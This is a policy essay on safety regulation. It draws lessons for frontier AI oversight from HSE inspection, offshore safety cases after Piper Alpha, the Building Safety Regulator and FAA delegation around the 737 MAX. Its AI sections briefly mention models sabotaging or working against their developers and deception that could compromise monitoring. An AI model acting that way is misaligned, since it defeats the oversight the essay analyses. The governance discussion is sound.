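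Trade unions, including Prospect, which represents inspectors and scientists, argue that the cuts drove out experienced people and weakened enforcement. The fall in prosecutions from 361 in 2018/19 to 216 in 2022/23, reported in British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, partly supports them, although the pandemic also disrupted inspections and courts. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, noted that notices fell from about 7,000 to 4,400 in 2024/25. The death rate did not rise over the same period. The cuts may have caused disease that will appear only later, or HSE may have dropped visits that prevented few deaths.

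Since October 2012 HSE has recovered some of its costs through Fee for Intervention. If an inspector finds a "material breach", one serious enough to put in writing, the employer pays for the time HSE spends on it. The hourly rate started at £124 and rose from £183 to £188 in April 2026, according to CC Consulting's *HSE Cost Recovery Rate Increase* (2026). A breach that takes HSE 15 hours to deal with now costs the employer £2,820. Employers that comply pay nothing under this scheme, but operators of major hazard sites pay separate rates, such as £218 an hour at large chemical plants, whether or not they break the law. HSE's total income and cost recovery was £126 million in 2024/25.

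The fee is justified on the grounds that lawbreakers should pay for the attention they need, but it also means that HSE earns money whenever its inspectors find fault. Martin Temple, who reviewed HSE for the government in 2014, called this a dangerous model and thought the fee had damaged HSE's reputation for impartiality. He recommended phasing it out unless the government could break the link between penalties and funding or show that the benefits outweighed the harm. The government kept the fee. HSE also used to decide disputes over its own bills. After OCS, a cleaning and maintenance company, took it to court, HSE agreed in 2017 to hand disputes to an independent panel.

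An AI institute could avoid this problem by charging every large developer a yearly levy that doesn't depend on whether the institute finds anything wrong.

### What an AI institute would need before it could inspect

An inspector needs a law to enforce. HSE has a statutory duty to make adequate arrangements for enforcing the 1974 act, and employers have duties under the act whether or not an inspector visits. British law places no comparable duties on frontier AI developers. Employers' duty to protect people outside their workforce could arguably cover a developer whose model hurt someone, but HSE has not used it that way.

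Parliament could write a general duty for AI developers to reduce the risk of serious harm so far as is reasonably practicable. The developer would have to prove that it had done enough, which makes sense because it holds most of the evidence. But the arithmetic in the machine guard example requires a death rate, and nobody can calculate one for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. HSE treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, but AI evaluators cannot yet estimate such frequencies. Enforcement would therefore have to rest on whether the developer followed good practice, such as testing its model, keeping records and acting on warnings, and someone would first have to write that practice down.

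The right of entry would also need translating, because a visit to an office reveals little about a model.

| What an HSE inspector can do | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Enter without an appointment | Test any model, including unreleased ones, at a time the institute chooses |
| Order that a scene stay undisturbed | Order the developer to preserve the model version and its logs after an incident |
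| Take samples and have machines dismantled | Test the model with its safeguards off, and examine how the developer trained it |
| Question staff, whose answers prosecutors cannot use against them | The same, for engineers and safety researchers |
| Prohibit a dangerous activity | Suspend a model, or one of its functions, in Britain |

Most frontier developers keep their models in the United States, where British inspectors have no powers. Parliament could make access for inspectors a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might leave the market instead, or its own government might forbid it to comply.

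AISI comes closest to meeting the last requirement, having staff who can interpret the evidence. Its researchers can already tell from a log whether a model cheated on a test. Building a legal case takes other skills, such as recording who handled a piece of evidence and defending a statistical result against a hostile expert. These skills take time to learn. HSE missed its target of 14,000 planned inspections in 2024/25 partly because training inspectors took longer than expected.

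Enforcement powers would also put AISI's voluntary access to unreleased models at risk, so it should not receive those powers until it has a legal right to test models without the developer's consent.

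## Moving from inspection to prior approval

HSE's inspectors usually see a workplace only after work has begun there. Parliament decided that this was too late for offshore oil platforms and tall blocks of flats, so companies must now satisfy a regulator before they start. The offshore change took 18 years and came only after two disasters.

### Flixborough and the duty to report hazards

In March 1974 staff at a chemical plant at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, found a crack in a reactor that was leaking flammable cyclohexane. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. Nobody calculated whether the pipe could take the pressure, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 workers and damaging more than 1,800 houses, shops and factories. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro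 UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* notes that more would have died on a weekday, when the main office block was staffed.

HSE, which opened the following January, asked a committee of experts how to control such sites. The committee's strategy began with locating them, and from 1983 companies holding large amounts of dangerous substances had to notify HSE. In December 1984 ministers laid the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations before Parliament (Hansard, 1984). These carried out a European directive named after Seveso, the Italian town where a factory released dioxin in 1976, and required operators of the most hazardous sites to send HSE a report on their hazards and precautions. HSE could use its ordinary powers if a report concerned it, but a site did not need HSE to accept its report before operating.

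These rules stopped at the coast. The Department of Energy, which also dealt with the oil companies' production, looked after safety offshore.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, one of its two pumps for condensate, a light liquid fuel, stopped. The night shift tried to start the other, not knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and fitted a cover that was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded, which cut the main power and disabled the control room. The crew had left the diesel fire pumps on manual during diving work, a practice found on no other platform. Larger explosions followed. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for instructions that never came. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or jumped into the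 sea.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He traced the leak to a poor handover between shifts and the failure of the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that shows everyone on a platform which equipment is under repair. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990). They had missed deficiencies that were easy to find. He blamed poor guidance and a persistent shortage of staff, but also doubted that this kind of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. An inspector who samples equipment for a day or two can spot a corroded valve, but is unlikely to be there when a night shift starts work unaware of what the day shift has dismantled.

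Punishment had not solved the problem either. A worker had died on Piper Alpha in 1987 after the same permit system broke down, and the courts had fined Occidental for it. Cullen also thought that detailed safety rules made matters worse in some areas, because they went out of date and companies focused on complying with the rules instead of looking for dangers.

The government and the opposition disagreed about how many inspectors the department had. In the debate on the report, recorded in Hansard (1990), the opposition's Frank Dobson said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. They were probably counting different groups. Wakeham conceded that recruitment was difficult because the oil industry wanted the same people, even though the department had raised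 pay by 23%.

### The move to HSE

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on the day it published his report. The main ones were to put offshore safety under a single regulator inside HSE and to require each operator to submit a safety case, setting out with evidence why its installation was acceptably safe.

Ministers first moved the day-to-day work to HSE by administrative action (Hansard, 1991), and HSE's Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff. For a year it enforced the law on another department's behalf, until the Offshore Safety Act 1992 gave HSE the power to do so in its own right. Barrell (1992), the division's chief executive, described its expansion in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The government planned to raise spending on offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Within a year the division had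 226 staff, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. Ministers made the safety case regulations in November 1992, and they took effect the following May.

### How a safety case gets accepted

The procedure for an existing platform had these steps:

1. The operator of a platform, or the owner of a drilling rig, wrote a safety case for each installation and consulted the workforce's safety representatives. Most companies hired contractors to calculate the risks.
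2. In the case, the company had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system worked, that independent auditors checked it, and that the crew would have a temporary refuge and a way off the platform.
3. HSE's specialists looked for gaps. They usually raised a concern informally and then in a written "Issue Note". The company had to resolve a Level 1 note before HSE could accept the case, while a Level 2 note might prevent acceptance.
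4. Senior managers at HSE decided whether to accept the case, and told the company and the workforce's representatives. A company that was refused could ask HSE's governing body to review the decision.
5. Inspectors used the accepted case to plan their visits and to check that the company was doing what it had promised.
6. The company had to submit major changes to the case for acceptance before making them. At first it also had to resubmit the whole case every three years. Since April 2006 it has had to review the case thoroughly at least every five years.

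A new platform needed an accepted safety case before it could start work. Its operator also had to submit a case at the design stage, but some companies did this too late for HSE to influence the design, partly because a detailed submission requires a nearly finished design.

Acceptance makes it lawful to operate a platform, but it does not mean HSE has certified the platform as safe. The company remains responsible and has to prove that it has done enough. Some in the industry objected that acceptance went beyond the onshore rules. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to demand proof of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. He added that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could escalate quickly.

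The Department of Energy did not charge for inspections, according to Hansard (1988). Under the new rules, companies paid to write their safety cases and improve their platforms. HSE has since also begun charging them for its assessors' time.

### What offshore safety cases cost and achieved

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the regulations' cost to the industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range that HSE's economists had forecast. Total safety spending after Piper Alpha was £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. Companies struggled to separate the cost of the regulations from their other safety spending, because many had started work before the regulations existed.

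By March 1995 HSE had sent companies 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. In a sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to a physical change or a significant change in management. The rest led only to a clearer explanation or more information. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. One floating platform got six new mooring lines, and a drilling rig got better heat protection on the route to its lifeboats. Another rig's owner could not show that the risks were tolerable, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. HSE argued, plausibly, that companies also fixed many problems before submitting their cases because they expected scrutiny, but nobody can count those repairs.

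For 13 installations with enough data, HSE compared the risk before and after the planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the figures came from the companies' own models rather than from accident records. HSE warned that the regulations were only one cause of the improvement. Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Managers at nine said the regulations had directly changed how their companies managed safety, while those at ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report.

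No British platform has had a disaster on this scale since 1988, but this is limited evidence that prior approval works. If such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in 38 years would still be *e*^(−38/20), or about 15%. Accepted safety cases also did not guarantee good maintenance. HSE condemned standards on North Sea installations in a three-year study published in 2007, according to Lloyd's List's *HSE sounds alarm over UK offshore rig safety standards*.

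HSE received 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline of November 1993. Over the next 16 months it accepted 89, although it had planned to complete 118. That left eight months to decide on most of the others, because operating without an accepted case would become illegal after 30 November 1995. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that the industry completed the change on time, but a regulator in that position has a strong reason to accept cases, since a refusal would shut down a working platform.

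### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Many offshore managers told the Aberdeen researchers that the process was too bureaucratic. Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, almost a quarter wrongly thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth wrongly thought that HSE wrote it.

Charles Haddon-Cave made a more serious criticism in his 2009 review of the RAF Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan. QinetiQ had wrongly signed off the aircraft's safety case. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and another 30% unclassified. The case missed the danger of fuel leaking onto very hot pipes, which is probably how the fire started.

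Haddon-Cave found the same problems in other military safety cases. Outside consultants wrote long documents in obscure language, crews and engineers had little say in them, and nobody updated them as the aircraft aged. He wanted short cases, written mostly by the people who ran the equipment and simple enough for them to use. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", since an author who sets out to prove safety tends to look for supporting evidence.

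The Nimrod safety case also had an institutional weakness, because the Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, needed it for operations, paid for the safety case and accepted it. Offshore, a body with no stake in the oil decided whether to accept a safety case. The ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

### The Building Safety Regulator

After the Grenfell Tower fire, a former chair of HSE, Judith Hackitt, reviewed the building rules for the government and recommended a similar system for tall blocks. From August 2021, HSE advised councils on fire safety in planning applications for tall buildings, but the councils made the decisions. The Building Safety Act 2022 then created the Building Safety Regulator inside HSE. Since October 2023, the regulator has had to approve the design of any new block of flats in England at least 18 metres or seven storeys high before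 construction starts, and give a further approval before residents move in. Developers also lost the right to choose who checked such buildings. Owners or managers of occupied blocks must write a safety case report, which the regulator can call in for assessment.

The regulator was supposed to decide on a new block within 12 weeks and on work to an existing one within eight. In 2025 approval of a new block typically took well over 30 weeks. The regulator had too few assessors, so it had to assemble a team of building inspectors, fire officers and engineers for each application. Many of them came from councils, fire services and private firms that were short of the same people. The regulator also turned back many early applications because the evidence was incomplete, and developers complained that they did not know what evidence it wanted.

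The delays themselves created safety risks, because the queue also held up work to remove dangerous cladding. In December 2025 the House of Lords' Industry and Regulators Committee called the delays unacceptable. It also questioned why small jobs in existing flats had to go through much the same process as major building work.

In June 2025 the government announced new leaders for the regulator, more than 100 extra staff and a plan to take it out of HSE. Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, became its chair. The regulator began handling applications for new blocks in a dedicated unit that it supervised directly, and later that year reported that these were moving much faster than the old ones. On 27 January 2026 it became a separate body under the housing ministry. The move gave it its own board and a clearer line to ministers, but did not in itself add any trained building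 inspectors. The improvement began while the regulator was still part of HSE, so the extra staff and the new way of working explain it better than the move does.

Existing offshore platforms kept producing while HSE assessed their safety cases, so slow assessment did not stop production. The Building Safety Regulator, however, had to finish its assessment before a new project could start. An AI law that required approval before release would work like the building rules, and a developer might lose its lead over a competitor while waiting for approval.

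### Safety cases for frontier AI

The most detailed early proposal for AI came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four parts:

| Part | What the developer states | Example from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which model, with which safeguards and users, and for how long | A model that anyone with a free account can use, with a new case due after a year's expected progress |
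| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Arguments | Why the objectives hold | The model cannot do certain dangerous things |
| Evidence | Tests, expert judgements and records | Evaluation results and reports by outside testers |

The developer writes the safety case, independent reviewers challenge it, and a company board or a regulator decides. Developers already publish frameworks that set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A safety case would also have to explain why following the framework makes a particular model safe enough.

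The proposal describes four ways to argue that a model is safe. The developer can claim that the model is not capable of serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have vouched for it. Only the claim of inability has reasonably established tests, and that claim will stop being true once models become capable enough. Developers would then need the other arguments, which have much weaker evidence, at a time when models could do more harm.

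Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to detailed rules for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more than regulators, and only a few wealthy companies would have to comply. They concede that outsiders can scrutinise safety cases less easily than published rules, and that subjective review leaves room for favouritism. They also concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work in any industry.

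AISI researchers have since helped write sketches of safety cases for several kinds of argument, including that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and that monitoring would catch a model working against its developer. These are worked examples for other researchers and do not clear any model for release. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found the same limit in work on AI in nuclear plants and similar settings, where the few published safety cases dealt with hypothetical systems.

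Developers have voluntarily adopted parts of the method. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case to be reviewed before the release of a model that reaches certain thresholds. Anthropic published a report in 2025 arguing that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was very low, and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the report. In both cases the company decides what is safe enough, and no outside body can refuse approval.

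### What AI assessors would lack

Offshore assessors knew which hazards to look for because fire, explosion, flooding and collapse had all destroyed installations before, and they could tell from a platform's equipment where each might start. For AI, experts still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible and how a model would contribute to them. A developer could write a thorough safety case about biological weapons and omit a more important danger.

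Offshore assessors could also point to accepted standards. HSE told two rig owners that a device for removing gas from drilling fluid did not meet the British standard, and the owners replaced or modified it. An AI assessor who doubts a test has no comparable standard to cite. The numerical objective in the proposal for AI doesn't solve this. With no events observed in *n* years of operation, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years of use without a disaster. The case would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, and on a judgement about how those abilities translate into deaths.

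There is also no body of trained assessors. Someone who designs evaluations can judge another person's, but deciding on a whole case also means weighing expert opinion, assessing the developer's management, writing reasons that will survive an appeal, and sometimes refusing a company that has spent billions. In HSE's offshore sample, around 40% of the concerns were about the analysis of hazards and risks and another 15% were about management. A team that could only run tests would miss much of what these concerns cover.

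### How HSE gained the power to approve

HSE gained its powers to approve offshore platforms and tall buildings after disasters, each followed by a public inquiry or review that recommended the change. In both cases, Parliament made it an offence to start without approval. The outcomes differed, mostly because HSE was better prepared for the platforms. It had read safety reports from onshore plants for years, knew almost exactly how many cases would arrive, and more than doubled its offshore staff before the first ones came in. For tall buildings, its Building Safety Regulator had no fixed number of applications to plan for and depended on borrowed assessors.

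| | Offshore platforms | Tall blocks of flats | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 216 existing installations, known in advance | New blocks and building work, arriving at any time | Few developers, but new models every few months |
| Standards to cite | Engineering standards alongside broad goals | Building regulations, with unclear demands for evidence | None agreed for catastrophic risks |
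| Assessors at the start | 108 inspectors by April 1992, before the regulations took effect | Many borrowed from councils, fire services and firms | Researchers at AISI, who have no power to accept or refuse |
| During the wait | Existing platforms kept working until November 1995 | Construction could not start | No rule exists |

The 1984 duty to report gave HSE several years of practice in reading onshore companies' reports before it had to decide whether offshore platforms could operate. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar start for AI, in which the law would require developers to submit a safety case when they release a model but would not let the regulator block the release. Assessors could then learn which arguments held up, and publish what they expected, before they had to make decisions. However, the 1984 duty did not cover offshore platforms, so it did nothing for the crew of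 Piper Alpha. A reporting law for AI would therefore need to cover models that developers use only internally, as well as those they sell.

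## Delegating certification to manufacturers in aviation

The Building Safety Regulator delayed builders because it had too few assessors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also been short of staff for decades, and it copes by authorising engineers employed by manufacturers to do most of the checking on its behalf. The FAA calls these engineers and their companies designees.

### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

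A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design and all its parts. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases of certification, two of which concern the factory. A design goes through these steps:

1. The company briefs the FAA on the design and applies. The FAA assigns a project manager and works out how many staff it needs.
2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the design must meet. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these are normally the rules in force on the date of the application, plus special conditions that the FAA sets for the design. The company can also ask for an exemption, or argue that a different solution is equally safe.
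3. The company writes certification plans. For each rule, it states whether it will show compliance by a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation, and the FAA has to agree that the method is sound.
4. The company builds prototypes, and inspectors check that they match the design. After the company's own tests, the FAA authorises official flight tests and oversees them.
5. For each rule, someone with the FAA's authority examines the evidence and makes a "finding" that the design complies.
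6. A final board confirms that the design has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

A manufacturer applying for certification must show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. For example, everyone on board a large airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. In 2006 Airbus showed this for its A380 by evacuating 873 people in 78 seconds. Someone other than the designers then has to decide whether the trial was fair and the result sufficient. Most rules don't require a demonstration on this scale, and a finding may rest on a stress calculation or a report on the flammability of a seat cover. A new airliner needs thousands of these findings.

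### From individual engineers to company-wide authorisation

The main work the FAA delegates is making findings. For more than half a century it has appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, as Designated Engineering Representatives. The FAA chose each engineer, set the subjects on which they could make findings, and dealt with them directly, though their employer paid their salary.

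The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created a company-wide version, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It replaced several older schemes for organisations, let more companies apply and widened the tasks they could take on. The FAA wanted a more efficient system that it could supervise in a standard way. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

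A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) sets up a separate unit whose members act for the FAA. The company employs and pays them, but they answer to the FAA for their delegated work, according to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. The company also selects them. FAA engineers once spoke directly to each representative, but communication now usually passes through the ODA administrator, a company employee. In 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the company was appointing people without enough expertise, according to The Daily Herald's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification*.

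The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do the work and to protect them from interference and conflicting duties. The company must also follow an FAA-approved procedures manual. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44736*, the FAA must inspect the delegated work regularly. A dedicated FAA team oversees each company. The FAA can suspend or end an authorisation, but in July 2025 only one was suspended and 74 were active, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025).

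The FAA itself sets the certification basis, grants exemptions, and issues the type certificate for a new design and a factory's first production certificate. It can also reserve any finding for its own staff, and a unit member may not issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved.

### How many people check, and how much they delegate

Most of the figures below come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026). The information on engineers' departures comes from AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026).

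| | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations with an ODA, end of 2025 | 72 |
| Other designees for aircraft certification, end of 2025 | 1,889 |
| FAA aviation safety staff, January 2026 | 7,477 |
| FAA inspectors for the manufacture of large aircraft, end of fiscal 2025 | 57 |
| Safety engineers hired in fiscal 2025 | 60 |
| Safety engineers lost in fiscal 2025 | 91 |

Supervision at a single company can be thinner than the national totals suggest. In the late 2010s Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. If each of the 45 had spent 1,600 hours a year solely on supervision, that would have amounted to about 48 hours per Boeing delegate.

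The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that designees made about 90% of the compliance decisions at one aircraft manufacturer (DOT OIG 2011), and reported the same share four years later. The 2011 report did not present this as a national average. The share counts every decision equally. A company could make 95% of the decisions while the FAA kept the few most important to safety, or make only 60% but include those, so the percentage is not very informative unless the regulator also publishes which decisions it kept.

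### Why the FAA delegates

American civil aviation includes more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 aircraft operators (DOT OIG, 2015). The FAA could not inspect all of them. The agency argued that without delegation, aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed" (AIN, *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking*, 2015).

Manufacturers also know things that a regulator would struggle to learn. An engineer who has spent ten years on one family of flight-control computers knows how they fail and which test results are suspiciously good. FAA (2021) told Congress that a company needs enough certification experience to qualify for an ODA, so the scheme draws on people who already know both the product and the rules.

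Delegation also saves the state money. If the FAA had employed Boeing's 1,500 delegates itself, at an assumed $200,000 each, it would have paid $300 million a year to check one company. The real cost would have been lower, though still large, because many delegates also did other work for Boeing.

The safety record gives delegation some support, since American airlines became extremely safe during the decades when designees made most of the findings. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) acknowledged the FAA's excellent record while examining its oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. But better engines and training also contributed, so the record may show only that delegation did not prevent the improvement.

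### How a regulator loses the skill to check

Engineers learn to judge evidence partly by making findings. When designees make 90% of findings, the regulator's staff get less practice, and new recruits may never see a whole system through certification. Staff then find it harder to question a designee's work on an unfamiliar system, which gives the regulator a reason to delegate that system too.

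Reviewers have described this problem for more than 40 years. In 1980 a National Research Council committee, set up after a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago, warned that the FAA's technical competence was falling behind the industry's. In 1993 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification work. FAA staff had not understood the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to check it, so they left that work to designees. According to AirInsight, a 2021 Senate committee report on whistleblowers found that the FAA at times lacked the ability to certify complex aircraft systems.

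Pay and age make the loss harder to reverse. The FAA competes with manufacturers for the same engineers, and its aviation safety recruits are 46 on average, so it depends on industry to train them. Over the coming decade, it plans to hire an average of 75 safety engineers a year and expects to lose 66, a net gain of about nine. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists the FAA's reliance on delegation and its difficulty recruiting, training and keeping inspectors among the obstacles to effective oversight.

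At its 2025 webinar, the FAA listed safety analysis, human factors and cybersecurity among the subjects in which it is expanding delegation. It also presented the 2024 scorecard for companies with an ODA, which showed lower performance and more non-compliance, though a new rating scale may explain part of the drop in scores. Even so, human factors is awkward to delegate, because findings about how pilots will react depend more on judgement than measurements of metal fatigue do.

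A regulator can limit the decline in its staff's expertise by making some findings itself in every technical subject, including routine ones, and changing its selection from project to project. If it kept only the most critical findings, its staff would have to judge the hardest cases without having practised on easier ones.

### Europe's approved design organisations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but they don't act for the state. EASA approves a company as a design organisation once the company shows that it has competent staff and a system for checking its own designs. Engineers who did not produce a piece of work verify that it meets the rules, and a separate monitoring function checks that the system works. The company then signs a declaration that the design complies.

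EASA decides how closely to involve itself in each part of a project based on how new and complex the part is, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed before. It examines the evidence where it sees the most risk and accepts the company's word on the rest. The company can approve minor changes itself, but EASA issues the type certificate.

The European arrangement makes responsibility clearer because no employee has to serve both the company and the regulator, but it provides no more independent checking. An EASA engineer who skips a document trusts the manufacturer just as an FAA engineer does, and EASA's choice of what to examine is only as good as its engineers' judgment of where the risks are. The American system at least gives delegates a legal duty to the regulator, which an engineer can cite when a manager presses for a quick signature.

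### Britain rebuilds its design expertise

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) certified British designs until 2003, when EASA took over this work for the European Union. Some British specialists moved to EASA, and the CAA kept national tasks such as overseeing airlines. When Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, the CAA had to certify designs for the first time in 17 years.

ADS, the trade body for British aerospace companies, estimated in 2020 that matching EASA's expertise would take about ten years and cost £30 million to £40 million a year. Britain had been paying EASA between £1 million and £4 million a year. ADS wanted Britain to stay in EASA, so it had a reason to estimate high, and the CAA does not need to match everything EASA can do. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that a country saves a lot of money by sharing a regulator. The CAA's 1,270 staff in 2022 also had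 to cover pilots, airlines, airports and airspace.

The CAA kept the European system of approved design organisations, which lets a small authority rely on companies' internal checks. In 2023 it approved Vertical Aerospace, a Bristol company developing an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, as a design organisation. Applicants pay for the CAA's work on their designs, and a company that wants to sell a new type in both Britain and the EU has to deal with two authorities.

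AI safety institutes could lose skills in a similar way if they specialised in different evaluations and relied on each other's results. This would save money, but an institute that stopped testing for cyber risks would need years to rebuild that ability if its partner withdrew. Each institute should keep enough people to repeat some of its partners' tests.

### Checking in-house or paying an auditor

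A government that does not want employees to check their own company's designs can hire enough staff to check them itself, or require an outside auditor.

| Arrangement | Who employs the checker | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA delegation | Manufacturer | Close knowledge of the product at little cost to the state | The checker's career depends on the company |
| EASA approval of the company | Manufacturer | Clear responsibility | The authority takes unexamined work on trust |
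| In-house checking | Government | No commercial interest in the result | Slow when staff are scarce |
| Paid auditor | Audit firm | Can pay market salaries and compare companies | May want to please whoever pays |

HSE's own assessors checked offshore safety cases and stayed independent, but they fell behind schedule. The FAA has far more findings to make, so checking everything in-house would require a much larger agency or make certification much slower.

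Financial auditing shows the risk of having companies pay their own auditors. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). Andersen was reviewing work it had helped design, and a harsh audit might have lost it a large client. Paying auditors through an insurer, a regulator or an industry levy would weaken the incentive to be lenient, but there is little evidence so far on how well these alternatives work.

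### What each arrangement could assure about AI

Brundage and colleagues propose private audits of frontier developers under public oversight. An auditor would look at the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making, because a developer with a safe public product may also have a riskier model that outsiders never see. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor has verified and how much it has taken on trust.

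| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for weeks, with some private information | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some company tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
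| AAL-3 | Monitors all models and major decisions for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Assumes the company may cheat, and inspects hardware and sites without warning | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are rough, and the dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments being made soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

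Delegating certification to a developer's employees would not meet any of these levels on its own, because the auditor must be independent of the company. The employees would have the deep access that AAL-3 requires, but the public would still rely on the company's honesty. The employees could, however, prepare records and test results for an outside AAL-2 auditor to sample.

An institute's in-house testing is closest to AAL-1 today, because developers decide what to show the institute. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. With a legal right to records and interviews, it could plausibly reach AAL-2 for a handful of companies, but it would have to drop some research. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, for access to secret information and the power to enforce.

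Paid auditors can already provide AAL-1, and the proposal counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. For AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because governments struggle to recruit specialists and because one body should not hold all the power over AI oversight. This preference deserves some scepticism because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from mandatory audits. The shortage of specialists is also a bigger obstacle than funding, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI.

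An FAA designee applies a written rule by a method agreed in advance. Without agreed standards for AI, a developer's employee would have to decide what "safe" means and whether the model meets that definition. For AI, delegation would be better suited to narrow tasks with a checkable answer, such as certifying that the model on sale is the version the institute tested. An institute could verify a sample of those certificates, and the law could penalise false ones.

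## Supervising delegated certification after the 737 MAX

Delegation works only if the regulator learns what its delegates know. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it did not understand the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without any command from the pilots, although several Boeing employees who represented the agency knew of problems with it. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS.

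### What MCAS was for

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. To save fuel and compete with Airbus, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. A flight control function called MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes its purpose as keeping the MAX's handling consistent with earlier 737s. But an international review team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that without MCAS the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules at high speed.

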